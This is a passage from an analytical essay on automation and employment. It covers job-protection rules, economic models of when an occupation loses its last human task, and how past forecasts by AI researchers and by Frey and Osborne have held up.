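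The railroad dispute provides a partial test. Soon after the 1963 award, the firemen's union represented about 27,800 people at the large railroads, nearly all of whom did firemen's work or moved locomotives around depots, according to Presidential Emergency Board No. 164's *PEB 164 Report*. In 1969 the union merged with three others into one that also represented conductors and brakemen. The merged union's leaders agreed in 1985 to let an arbitrator decide the firemen's future if negotiations failed. Each occupation could veto the deal, and the firemen's committees rejected it by 46 to 43, although the committees for all the other occupations approved it.

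Parker would predict that split, but the timing fits less well. The merged union struck over the firemen's jobs in 1970, only a year after it formed, so representing more occupations did not immediately make it more willing to concede.

Unions that resist automation often end up bargaining over how jobs will be eliminated. Dockworkers in Rotterdam struck against automation in January 2016 and accepted it that July in return for job guarantees into 2020. The Las Vegas hotel workers' union settled in 2018 for retraining and advance notice. New York's elevator unions were less successful at keeping their members' main job, although a few elevator operators stayed on in the subway.

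### Safety or protection for people already in the job

Supporters of these rules think a person is needed to guard against rare failures and to be accountable for what goes wrong. Critics think the people who benefit from a job use safety as a respectable reason to keep it. Both can be right about the same rule, because a safety argument may be sound even if the person making it has a financial interest in the job.

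One way to tell whether a rule served safety or economic interests is to ask what would have persuaded its defenders to give up the job. In 1981 ALPA accepted that a third crew member might become unnecessary if conditions in the air improved. The firemen's representatives in 1985 named no such condition. By then four official bodies had found freight and yard firemen unnecessary, so safety can't easily explain the job's last two decades. New Jersey's first ban also looks more like protection from cheaper competitors, given who sponsored it, though the later concern for disabled drivers is reasonable. Neither explanation fits Boston Light, since Congress protected that one historic post and let all the others be eliminated.

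McLucas and colleagues doubted that job security alone motivated the pilots, because unnecessary costs could ruin their employers. This is not very convincing as a general argument, since an extra salary adds only a little to the cost of each flight but is the third crew member's whole income.

### Rules that require a person today

Dockworkers on the US Atlantic and Gulf coasts ratified a contract in February 2025 that bans fully automated terminals and equipment until September 2030. It allows other new machinery if people still help run it. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in August 2025, lets therapists use AI for paperwork and similar support but bans anyone from offering therapy by AI in place of a licensed professional. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, software may review a health insurance claim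 first, but only a licensed clinician may decide to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

These rules differ in how much they obscure what the technology can do. Automated container terminals already operate in other countries, so the number of American dockworkers in 2029 will be a poor guide to what port machinery can do. It is much less clear whether a chatbot can safely treat a person in crisis, and Illinois may be protecting patients from a real weakness in the technology. The California rule could leave employment unchanged while the work changes completely, because a doctor who studies each file and one who approves whatever the software recommends both count as one employed doctor.

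A new rule protecting a job can be an early sign that a machine is nearly ready to do it, since people rarely ban something nobody is about to do. New Jersey acted when a self-service station was already open, and Congress acted just as the Coast Guard was about to automate Boston Light. But legislators also respond to fear and to bad products, and the railroads promised to keep firemen when only about one locomotive in 200 was a diesel. A new rule is therefore a reason to test the machine, but it doesn't prove that the machine is ready.

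Repealing a rule can also mislead, because the job losses that follow may look like the effect of new technology. If the number of petrol attendants in Oregon falls sharply after the 2023 rule change, the fall will coincide with rapid progress in AI but have almost nothing to do with it. Anyone forecasting the end of a protected job has to predict elections, court rulings and contract talks as well as technology. For American dockworkers, the expiry of their contract in 2030 may matter more than any advance in robotics before then.

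## Economic models of when a job loses its last human task

Machines have eliminated very few occupations, even though no law or contract protects most of them. Economists explain this with models of how an occupation's tasks depend on one another. The models differ on what happens to the last few tasks, and therefore on whether occupations would disappear early, late or many at a time.

### Counting core tasks

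In the simplest model, machines do a share b of all the tasks in an economy, and a given job has n core tasks. If the tasks are independent, so that knowing machines do one of them reveals nothing about the others, the probability that machines do all n is bⁿ.

| Share of tasks machines do | Jobs with 3 core tasks that need no person | Jobs with 20 core tasks | Jobs with 40 core tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
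| 50% | 13% | 0.0001% | practically none |
| 90% | 73% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 86% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 97% | 82% | 67% |

Twenty tasks is a realistic number for one job, since *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* counts an average of 18.5 tasks per occupation in the O*NET database, although some jobs could run without all of their listed tasks. When machines do 90 percent of tasks, only 12 percent of the 20-task jobs can run without people. If machines took over one more percentage point of tasks every year for a century, the other 88 percent of these jobs would lose their last human task in the final decade.

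Real jobs vary in their number of core tasks. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, allow for this in a general formula for the share of jobs that people still hold:

J = Σ pₙ(1 − bⁿ)

Here pₙ is the share of jobs with n core tasks. Suppose half of all jobs have 3 core tasks and half have 20. When machines do 95 percent of tasks, people still hold 14 percent of the 3-task jobs and 64 percent of the 20-task jobs, or 39 percent overall. As b approaches 1, J approaches the average number of core tasks multiplied by (1 − b). That average is 11.5, so automating the last 1 percent of tasks eliminates roughly a tenth of all jobs.

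Pay might not fall before jobs lose their last human tasks. In Edhan and Hellman's model, total labour income falls near full automation, partly because people hold fewer jobs, but average income in the remaining jobs can stay level or even rise.

The formula also suggests that Bessen's census count reveals little about task automation. If every occupation had 20 core tasks, the formula implies that one occupation in 271 would be lost when machines did about 76 percent of all tasks. With ten core tasks each, the figure would be 57 percent. Neither percentage is an estimate of how much work machines had taken over by 2010, because the formula ignores cost, demand and law.

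### When tasks depend on the same capability

The model's weakest assumption is that tasks are automated independently of one another. With 20 core tasks per job and machines doing 95 percent of tasks, the average job has one task left for a person. The formula implies that 36 percent of jobs can run without people, but the share could be anywhere from zero, if every job keeps one human task, to 95 percent, if all the human tasks belong to 5 percent of jobs.

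Suppose each job keeps one human task, and all these tasks require the same missing capability, such as handling small objects in a cluttered room. The number of fully automatable occupations would stay at zero while machines' share of the work rose from zero to 95 percent. A single advance would then make every occupation automatable. Automatic doors removed the last barrier to automating one occupation, the elevator operator, but a missing capability in AI could hold back the automation of hundreds.

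How far real jobs resemble this case depends on why AI cannot yet do some tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* describes AI's abilities as broad but uneven, with sharp differences even between neighbouring steps of the same work. That would leave many jobs with some tasks that AI cannot do. If AI fails at these tasks for unrelated reasons, researchers will solve them one at a time and occupations will become automatable gradually, but if most of the failures have a common cause, they will be solved together.

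Employers' incentives could make the losses even more sudden. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, considers a task that costs $10 million to automate. Suppose the firm has 200 people in the job, each paid $60,000 a year. If this is the only task they still do, automating it saves $12 million a year and recovers the cost in ten months. If it is one of 20 tasks that take equal time, automating it frees 5 percent of their time, worth at most $600,000 a year, and recovering the cost takes nearly 17 years.

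Firms therefore have more reason to automate a job with few tasks, and Imas worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants. A reader commenting on Imas's essay added that if other companies automate 19 of a job's 20 tasks first, a firm that had no reason to invest would then need only one more machine to replace the worker, and the job could disappear almost overnight.

A job has no fixed number of tasks. Elevator operators seemed to have one task but had about seven. A short list of core tasks may only mean that whoever wrote it did not know the job well.

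### Weavers, tellers and demand

The core-task formula counts occupations rather than workers, and automation can increase the number of workers in an occupation, as it did in weaving. According to Bessen, inventors automated the weaver's tasks one after another, including replacing empty bobbins and fixing broken threads. This eliminated 98 percent of the labour per yard, so each weaver could make about 50 times as much cloth. The number of weavers still grew, so sales must have risen more than fiftyfold, helped by population growth as well as lower prices.

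The price elasticity of demand, ε, measures how strongly customers respond to price. It is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose labour is the only cost, wages stay the same, and automation multiplies each worker's output by a. The price falls to 1/a of its old level and sales grow by a factor of a^ε. The number of jobs then changes by a factor of:

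a^ε ÷ a = a^(ε − 1)

Jobs grow if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. If output per worker rose fiftyfold, an elasticity of 1.2 would multiply jobs by 2.2, while 0.8 would cut them by 54 percent. The elasticity can also fall as people get enough of a product, which eventually happened with cloth.

Bank tellers are the other well-known example. Cash machines took over much of their cash handling, which made branches cheaper to run, so American banks opened more of them. Bessen calculated that the number of tellers, measured in full-time jobs, grew by 2 percent a year from 2000 to 2013, much faster than the labour force. That growth is a poor guide to later years because the figures cover little of the move to banking by phone. Phone banking gives customers less reason to visit a branch, and cheaper branches won't raise the demand for tellers if customers stop using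 them.

Automation in one occupation can also take work from another. Bessen's model includes the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily a firm can replace one occupation's work with another's. When machines make designers more productive, typesetters at the same firm lose jobs if σ exceeds ε, that is, if the firm shifts work between the two occupations more readily than customers respond to the lower price. In US data from 1980 to 2013, average computer use in an occupation was associated with employment growth about 1.7 percent a year faster. But occupations grew more slowly when other workers in their industry used computers, and the net association was only about 0.45 percent a year. These are correlations, so some of the growth may have come from employers buying computers for occupations that were already expanding.

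When demand is added to the core-task model, an occupation could end abruptly. Suppose a job has 20 tasks that take equal time and machines take over 19 of them. Each worker can now serve 20 times as many customers. With a demand elasticity of 1.2, employment grows by 82 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, it falls by 78 percent, and if customers buy no more at all, it falls by 95 percent. Even a 95 percent fall would not meet a 99 percent threshold for elimination. With fixed demand, employment would fall that far only if the last task took less than 1 percent of the original time. Once a machine takes over the last task, employment goes to zero whatever the elasticity, so an occupation could be larger than ever just before it disappears.

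### Why the last task gets harder to automate

In Bessen's model, workers use the time that machines free up to produce more. In *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb 2026), workers instead use it to do their remaining tasks better. The title refers to the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used that accident to illustrate production in which one bad part can ruin the whole, so the product's value depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together.

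Suppose a worker has four hours for four tasks and spends an hour on each, which gives every task a quality of 1. Output is the product of the four qualities, 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. A machine then takes over one task at a quality of 0.8. The worker now has 80 minutes for each of the other three tasks, which raises their quality to 1.33. Output increases to 0.8 × 1.33³, or about 1.9, even though the machine does its task slightly worse than the worker did.

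The general formula for output, when machines of quality θ do k of n tasks and a worker with h hours does the rest, is:

θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here a is the quality that the worker achieves per hour. With four tasks, four hours and a = 1, the results are:

| Tasks automated | Output when θ = 0.8 | Machine quality at which automating this task starts to raise output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | – |
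| One | 1.90 | 0.42 |
| Two | 2.56 | 0.59 |
| Three | 2.05 | 1.00 |
| All four | 0.41 | 4.00 |

A machine less than half as good as the worker can take over the first task without lowering output. To do the same with the last task, it has to be four times as good as the worker originally was, because the worker now spends all four hours on that task. Gans and Goldfarb call this concentration of time on the remaining tasks the "focus" mechanism. It can raise the wages of workers in partly automated jobs, and it makes the last task the hardest to automate.

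Adoption can also come in jumps. Suppose renting a machine costs 1.5 units of output per task. When machine quality is just below 1, the firm does best with no machines. When quality is just above 1, the firm does better with two machines, although a single machine would still lose money. A very small improvement therefore takes the firm from no automated tasks to two. Counting only the firm's automated tasks would show no progress before the jump, even if the machines had been improving steadily for years.

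The example depends heavily on the assumption that twice the time gives twice the quality, without limit. A lawyer who spends four hours on a contract instead of one will probably improve it, but not fourfold. If extra time added nothing, a machine of quality 1 would be good enough for all four tasks at once and the worker would have no protection. The focus mechanism should therefore delay elimination most in jobs where extra attention makes a large difference, such as diagnosis or negotiation. The last column of the table also leaves out the possibility that a firm might accept a somewhat worse product to save a salary.

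In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans applies this to a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents. The lawyer could spend the time testing a strategy, and the better service might attract more clients. Or there might be less legal work and fewer lawyers doing it. Gans adds that wages become harder to predict once an employer can credibly threaten to automate the whole job. The worker's remaining task may be more valuable than before, but the employer also has a better alternative to paying the worker to do it.

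The last task may also stay human because accuracy is expensive. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* models each improvement in an AI system as costing more than the one before, so going from good to nearly perfect can cost many times as much as getting to good. A firm then does best to let the system handle most of a task and pay people to do the rest, perhaps permanently. The paper applies the model to 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting parts. For a firm building its own system, automation was worth its cost for about 11 percent of the wages paid for these tasks, and most of the saving came from partial automation.

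That result changes considerably when firms share the development cost. If one supplier serves every firm that needs the task, each firm pays only a little of that cost, and the best choice is usually to automate the large majority of the task, leaving a small human share. This shows a weakness of the core-task formula, which counts each task as either automated or not. If machines did 95 percent of the work in each of a job's 20 tasks, the formula would count no automated tasks, even though firms would need only a twentieth of the labour for the same output.

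### Weak and strong bundles

A firm can take a task away from a worker only if someone or something else can do it separately. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, where AI can either help the worker with one of them or do it alone while a person does the other. In a "weak bundle", the tasks are cheap to separate, so AI takes one and the job becomes narrower. If demand is also inelastic enough, employment or earnings fall. In a "strong bundle", separation is too costly, so AI makes the worker better at the whole job but does not replace anyone.

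*The task is not the job*, Garicano's own account of the idea in Silicon Continent, gives several reasons why tasks might be hard to separate. Sometimes nobody can predict which task a customer will need. A Chinese customer-service company still needed people after using its own AI model for two years, because a call about a simple fault can turn into a delicate dispute, and constantly switching between AI and staff would cost too much. Doing one task can also make a person better at another. For example, a radiologist reads a scan more accurately after talking to the patient. And when a person and an AI system produce something together, responsibility for a mistake can be hard to establish.

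The essay contrasts accountants with bookkeeping clerks. Official projections for the decade to 2034 show the number of accountants growing by 5 percent and the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks falling by 6 percent. Recording transactions is easy to separate from other work, whereas an accountant interprets tax law for a particular client, signs the audit and is legally liable for it. The projections fit the theory but cannot confirm it, because they are forecasts.

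The number of travel agents has fallen more than 60 percent from its peak during the dot-com boom, as customers now book simple trips online. Meanwhile, average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. Silicon Continent concludes that machines took the weak part of the job and left agents the strong part, planning expensive trips. But some of the rise could have come from the lowest-paid agents leaving, which would raise the average even if nobody who stayed earned more.

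A strong bundle does not protect a job permanently. In both versions of the two-task model, a person still does the second task, so the model can show how a job becomes narrower but not how it ends. The cost of switching between AI and staff also disappears if AI can handle both the simple and the difficult calls. A strong bundle may therefore delay automation until machines can do the whole job, which then loses all its tasks at once. Legal responsibility could delay automation further. Silicon Continent accepts that AI systems might in principle acquire the standing to make binding decisions, but notes that the courts, licences and registries that let people do so took centuries to develop.

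### Chains of tasks

The order of the work matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* models a firm that has to complete a fixed sequence of steps. The firm can give a step to a person, or have AI do it and a person check the result. It can also have AI do several steps in a row, called a chain, with one check at the end. Because a longer chain still needs only one check, the firm may give AI a step that a person would do better.

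Suppose a report takes three steps: fetching the data, cleaning it and writing the text. AI succeeds 90 percent of the time at fetching and at writing, but only 50 percent of the time at cleaning. A person needs ten minutes to check a result and six minutes to clean the data by hand. AI starts again whenever a result fails the check. Considered alone, cleaning should stay with the person, because checking AI's attempts would take 20 minutes on average.

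If the person cleans the data, however, the fetched data and the finished text each need a separate check. The expected time is 11.1 + 6 + 11.1, or about 28 minutes. If AI does all three steps, it succeeds 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 40.5 percent of the time, and the single check takes about 25 minutes on average, counting repeats. The firm therefore saves time by having AI clean the data, even though AI gets that step wrong half the time.

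The example also shows why small improvements can lead to sudden reorganisation. The firm still gives the cleaning step to a person when AI succeeds at it 43 percent of the time, but not when AI succeeds 45 percent of the time. An employee who only cleaned data would lose the job over this small change, even though AI was still much worse at the work. The end of that occupation would therefore not prove that machines had mastered its task.

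In this model, someone has to check the end of every chain, so AI never works entirely without people. An occupation can disappear from the process only if a worker in another occupation does the checking. The model also assumes that a check takes the same time however many steps came before it. That is doubtful when the final result can hide an early mistake, as a well-written report can hide a badly cleaned dataset. If longer chains take longer to check, firms will keep more people in the middle of the process.

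Some evidence suggests that AI use follows this pattern. The paper combines records of how people use the AI model Claude with lists of the steps in business processes and occupations. AI does neighbouring steps together far more often than expected by chance. It is also more likely to do a step when it does the steps on either side, and it does less of the work when the steps suited to it are scattered. The evidence for occupations is weaker because a language model had to supply the order of the tasks, but the business processes, which practitioners had ordered, gave similar results.

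When the tasks AI can do are scattered through a job, the job may also change more suddenly in the end. An early version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can have AI research a topic, find examples and draft slides in one chain. A tutor mixes the same activities with questions and answers, so delegating the preparation saves little. The paper suggests that AI would instead enter tutoring as a complete tutor, once it can handle the whole exchange. AT&T faced a related problem with telephone switching, where it had to change many connected activities before replacing one task was worthwhile.

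### How firms redraw jobs

The core-task formula and the O-ring model keep the boundaries of a job fixed, but Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, lets employers move them. In this model, a job's wage depends on its most expert task. Giving simple tasks to an expert wastes expensive time, but giving them to someone else means that person has to work out what the expert has already done. Employers divide the work to balance these two drawbacks.

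This could eliminate an occupation even while people still do some of its work. In a hypothetical law firm, a lawyer costs $200 an hour and a paralegal $50. A case needs ten hours of document review, and a paralegal needs four more hours to learn background that the lawyer already knows. The review would cost $2,000 if the lawyer did it and $700 if a paralegal did, so the firm employs a paralegal. AI then cuts the review to one hour. The lawyer can now do it for $200, while the paralegal would cost $250 because learning the background still takes four hours. The firm no longer needs the paralegal, although a person still does a tenth of the review.

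Under the core-task formula, this paralegal's job would be safe until machines could do the last hour too. But if employers can move tasks between jobs, an occupation can disappear much earlier, because workers in another occupation can take over the remaining tasks. Gans finds that automation can eliminate a less expert job in this way while preserving the most expert one. However, if AI also summarised the background well enough for a paralegal to learn it in half an hour, the review would cost only $75, and the firm would have a reason to hire paralegals again.

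Other jobs could split. Gans describes a radiologist who reads images and advises other doctors, alongside a technical specialist who manages quality and oversees AI models. If AI starts reading the images, the hospital could combine advising and oversight in one broad clinical job, and the specialist's occupation would become part of the radiologist's. Or it could keep the two jobs separate and make the radiologist a full-time adviser, whom statisticians might no longer count as a radiologist. In both cases, people would still do the advising and the oversight.

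These models do not settle whether jobs will become broader or narrower. In the October 2026 version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, AI gives firms a reason to make jobs broader, but it can also reduce the cost of passing work between people, which offsets that reason.

Early freelancing data suggest that AI-related projects involve slightly more tasks and combine them in more unusual ways. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork found an average of 3.35 tasks in postings for AI-related projects and 3.19 in other postings. Pairs of tasks that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI made up 8.4 percent of the pairs in AI-related postings and 2.4 percent in the others. Nearly all of these unusual pairs combined two tasks that were each already common. The comparison does not show that AI caused the new combinations,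 since clients who want AI work may have unusual projects anyway, and the findings may not apply to permanent jobs. OpenAI also reports that 43.5 percent of the work-related ChatGPT messages it could link to an occupation's tasks concerned an occupation other than the user's own. These users may not do those tasks well enough to replace anyone, but two jobs might begin to merge this way.

### Early, late or in clusters

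| Model | What keeps people in the job | When elimination comes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent core tasks | Any task that machines do not do | Late, with most losses near full automation |
| Core tasks with one shared gap | A capability that machines lack | Late, in many occupations at once |
| Bessen | Work that remains after partial automation | Only with complete automation, possibly after years of job growth |
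| Gans and Goldfarb | The higher quality of work by someone with fewer tasks | Late, after jumps in adoption |
| *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* | The cost of near-perfect accuracy | Late or never, with larger job losses where firms share a system |
| Garicano and colleagues | The cost of separating tasks | Weak bundles shrink first; the model does not cover the end of a job |
| *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* | The need to check AI's output | Suddenly, for occupations in the middle of a chain |
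| Gans | The cost of passing work to someone else | Early for some junior occupations, while human work remains |

Some of these predictions conflict only because the models hold different things fixed. The O-ring model has one worker and a fixed job, so it cannot show a lawyer taking over the last of a paralegal's work. Gans's later model can, and it implies that a task that stays human protects only the occupation that ends up doing it. The fixed-job models are probably the better guide over a few years, while contracts and job descriptions change little. Models that let tasks move between occupations become more relevant over a few decades, because employers have time to reorganise.

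The disagreement about whether people will always have a part in the work is more fundamental. The chaining model assumes a final human check, and the two-task model assumes a task that AI leaves to a person, so neither is evidence that people will remain necessary. The core-task formula allows b to reach 1, and then no human task remains, but it gives no reason to expect that b will get there. Which assumption is right depends on how reliable AI becomes and who is liable for its mistakes, and we cannot determine either from a model of how firms arrange tasks.

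An occupation can disappear from the census list because machines do all its tasks, or because another occupation absorbs the tasks that machines cannot do. The first requires machines that can do the entire job, while the second could happen with AI that does 90 percent of the job, or that does one step badly but cheaply. Employment in the lost occupation falls to zero either way, so telling the two apart requires finding out whether workers in other occupations still do some of its tasks.

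## Forecasts that named occupations, and how they fared

Economic models can show how a job might lose its last human task, but not when. Several researchers and forecasting groups have given dates or probabilities for particular occupations, and some of these forecasts are now old enough to check. Most are about when a machine could do the job, not when employers will stop hiring people for it, so we can't judge whether the forecasts were right from the census record of one occupation lost to automation in 60 years.

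### What 2,778 AI researchers expected

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15 percent of those it contacted took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that half the respondents gave the years by which they thought an event had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. AI Impacts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

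One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which every occupation is fully automatable. Both questions excluded work for which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. AI Impacts had asked the same questions in 2016 and 2022.

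| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

These averages depend heavily on method. In 2023, respondents who named years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those who gave probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and combining the curves both require judgement. The FAOL date is especially doubtful because half the respondents gave no probabilities for anything beyond 2073. For them, a date such as 2116 comes from extending a curve more than 40 years past their last answer.

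Before the FAOL question, AI Impacts asked about four occupations. The averaged forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do the work of retail salespeople in roughly 10 years and truck drivers in about 12. The forecasts for surgeons and AI researchers were both more than 27 years, with AI researchers last. All four dates were earlier than in the 2022 survey, and AI Impacts reported that the date for AI researchers had moved 25 years earlier.

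Respondents also named an existing occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. The most common answers were computing and mathematical jobs (91 mentions), followed by jobs in the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). AI researchers may know better than most people how hard such work is to automate, or they may overrate the difficulty of their own field.

AI Impacts later began a fourth survey, but its blog listed no results from it in May 2026.

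### Why every job should take 69 years longer than every task

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, yet respondents put it 69 years later in 2023 and 104 years later in 2022. Different people answered the two questions, so individual respondents did not necessarily contradict themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

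*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* leaves the cause open but suggests several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This difference would explain the gap if respondents thought a catastrophe would probably set AI back by decades, but it seems unlikely that most of them did.

The order of the questions may have mattered more. People who answered the FAOL question had just thought about surgeons, AI researchers and an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, while those who answered the HLMI question had just considered narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or playing a computer game. Someone who has just imagined the occupation hardest to automate will probably give a later date for all occupations.

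The preprint of the survey adds that some respondents may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. The other answers don't support this very well. Respondents expected that machines would be able to wire a new house within about 17 years, well before HLMI, and they expected AI researchers, who do little physical work, to be automated later than surgeons.

Others may have answered about adoption despite the instruction to think about feasibility. A gap of 69 years would not be absurd then, since AT&T took about 60 years to replace its local operators after machines could do the work as well and more cheaply. But the similar length is only weak evidence that respondents were thinking about adoption.

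Many respondents probably did not take "every task" literally. They put HLMI 24 years away but the automation of AI researchers' jobs more than 27 years away, although AI research consists of tasks that people are paid to do. If a "task" means a narrow, well-specified piece of work, machines could do every task while people still decided what needed doing. In that case the two questions were about different events, and the gap between the forecasts comes partly from how respondents understood the word "task".

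The FAOL date has also been much less stable than the HLMI date. It moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in little more than a year, while the HLMI date moved by 1 year and then 13. FAOL is closer to meaning the end of every occupation, but the survey seems to measure it badly.

### Mathematics came early and truck driving did not

AI Impacts also asked when AI would be able to do 39 specific tasks, which are easier to check than whole occupations. One task was solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. In the averaged forecast, this had a 50% chance of becoming feasible within 27 years, by 2050.

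AI helped solve a Millennium Prize problem only three years later. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

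Alpöge guided the approach, so the proof may not meet the condition of no further human input. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), from the previous month, comes closer because Claude found the core algorithm with no human input. The paper refuted a central conjecture about how long computers need to solve a standard logic problem.

A forecast of an even chance by 2050 leaves some chance of success by 2026, so one early result does not prove it wrong. But other forecasts about mathematics also look too late. Respondents expected AI to need 22 years before it could routinely choose and prove theorems worthy of a top journal. The two proofs of 2026 would easily be important enough for such a journal, although two results don't show that AI can do this routinely. Respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could do either of these things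 in mathematics.

Some of the dates forecast in the 2016 survey, which Grace and colleagues described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, have now passed. Respondents expected AI to outperform people at translating languages by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026. Both forecasts were reasonable, and chatbots could write a good school essay some years before 2026. The forecast for writing a bestselling book moved from 2049 in the 2016 survey to around 2030 in the 2023 survey.

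Forecasts for truck driving moved the other way. In 2016 respondents expected AI to outperform truck drivers by 2027, 11 years away. The research group Epoch AI gives a median of 10 years in the 2022 survey, and the averaged forecast in 2023 was about 12 years. The predicted date had therefore moved back about as fast as time had passed. Retail work and surgery also had later dates in 2023 than in 2016, while the date for HLMI was 14 years earlier.

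None of these dates for the four occupations has arrived. When one does, employment figures won't be enough to tell whether the forecast was right. For truck drivers, someone would have to compare the cost and quality of a machine's work with those of a driver's across everything the driver does, including securing the load and dealing with a breakdown.

### Forty percent of paid tasks by 2023

In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked what share of work machines could do, without naming occupations. They surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They defined human tasks as all distinct tasks that people were currently paid to do, and explained that AI might be able to do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer.

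The median respondent thought AI could feasibly do 21.5 percent of these tasks in 2018, and expected 40 percent by 2023 and 60 percent by 2028. It is still unclear whether the 2023 forecast came true. Checking it would require a complete list of paid tasks, a rule for counting them, and a test of AI against a typical worker on each one. Depending on the rule, a task that a million people do all day could count the same as one that a few people do once a year.

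*GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, comes closest to testing the forecast of 40 percent but neither confirms nor refutes it. The study estimated that a language model alone could greatly speed up about 15 percent of US workers' tasks without lowering quality. Including software that others might build on such models, the estimate rose to between 47 and 56 percent. The forecast lies between these figures, but helping people work twice as fast is much easier than doing the task without them. The study also left out robots and other kinds of AI.

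Respondents did not share a clear idea of what they were estimating either. According to Epoch AI, their answers for 2028 ranged from 10 to 100 percent. People at the conference on human-level AI expected faster progress than those at the two more general conferences, so the median depended partly on who attended.

The survey's longer forecasts may help explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL. The median respondent gave AI an even chance of being able to do half of all paid tasks in 10 years, 90 percent in 25 years and 99 percent in 50 years. Going from 90 to 99 percent would therefore take as long as reaching 90 percent. Someone who reads "every task" as "nearly every task" might give a date in the 2040s, while someone thinking of the hardest occupation might give a date several decades later.

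Under the core-task formula, most jobs with 20 independent core tasks would lose their last human task as task automation rose from 90 to 99 percent. Fifteen of the 164 respondents expected that AI would never reach 99 percent.

### Frey and Osborne's 37 automatable occupations

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford, is the best-known forecast about named occupations. It reported that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation. The method could not show that almost half of all jobs would soon disappear, although many readers interpreted the figure that way.

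With the help of AI researchers, Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand according to whether machines could do every task in the occupation, and judged 37 of them fully automatable. They then described each occupation with nine variables from the O*NET database. Epoch AI groups these variables under perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Frey and Osborne fitted a statistical model relating the variables to the 70 labels, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They counted an occupation as high risk if its probability exceeded 70 percent.

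A score of 90 percent meant that an occupation resembled those the researchers had labelled automatable, not that it had a 90 percent chance of disappearing by some date. If the researchers had overestimated what machines could do when they assigned the labels, the scores would be too high across hundreds of occupations, however well the model fitted the data. Frey and Osborne suggested a horizon of perhaps a decade or two, but did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would automate.

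In 2016 Bessen checked the 37 occupations, which included accountants, loan officers and couriers, and found that none had been fully automated. Three years is a short time, but the result still counts against reading the labels as forecasts of elimination. If all 37 were going to disappear at an even pace over 20 years, five or six should have gone by then. At the census base rate, the expected number would be about 0.007.

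The result counts less against the claim that the occupations were automatable, because suitable machines might have been available that employers had not yet bought. But the researchers had labelled these jobs automatable with 2013 technology, and machines that could do everything an accountant did would have been very valuable, so it seems more likely that some of the labels were wrong. Official projections still show the number of accountants growing until 2034.

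Other researchers kept Frey and Osborne's general approach but looked at what individual workers did. One bookkeeper might enter invoices all day while another spends half the week sorting out problems with clients. Frey and Osborne gave both the same automation risk score because they share an occupation. A method based on each worker's tasks can give the second bookkeeper a lower score. Arntz and colleagues used such a method and found in 2016 that only 9 percent of jobs across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were at high risk of automation.

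Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics tested claims of this kind against employment records in *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (2022). He found little sign that job losses had accelerated in occupations often cited as threatened by AI and robots, or that employment had departed from earlier trends. His findings are good evidence that the alarm of the 2010s was premature, but much weaker evidence about the effects of AI systems that became widely available after the paper was published.

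Epoch AI's review is somewhat more favorable to scores of this type. It found that measures of exposure to software and robots partly matched later changes in hiring and wages, with early evidence of the same for AI. But the measures differed widely on which occupations were most automatable, and almost none gave dates. A ranking can therefore help in deciding which occupations to watch without helping to forecast when one will end.

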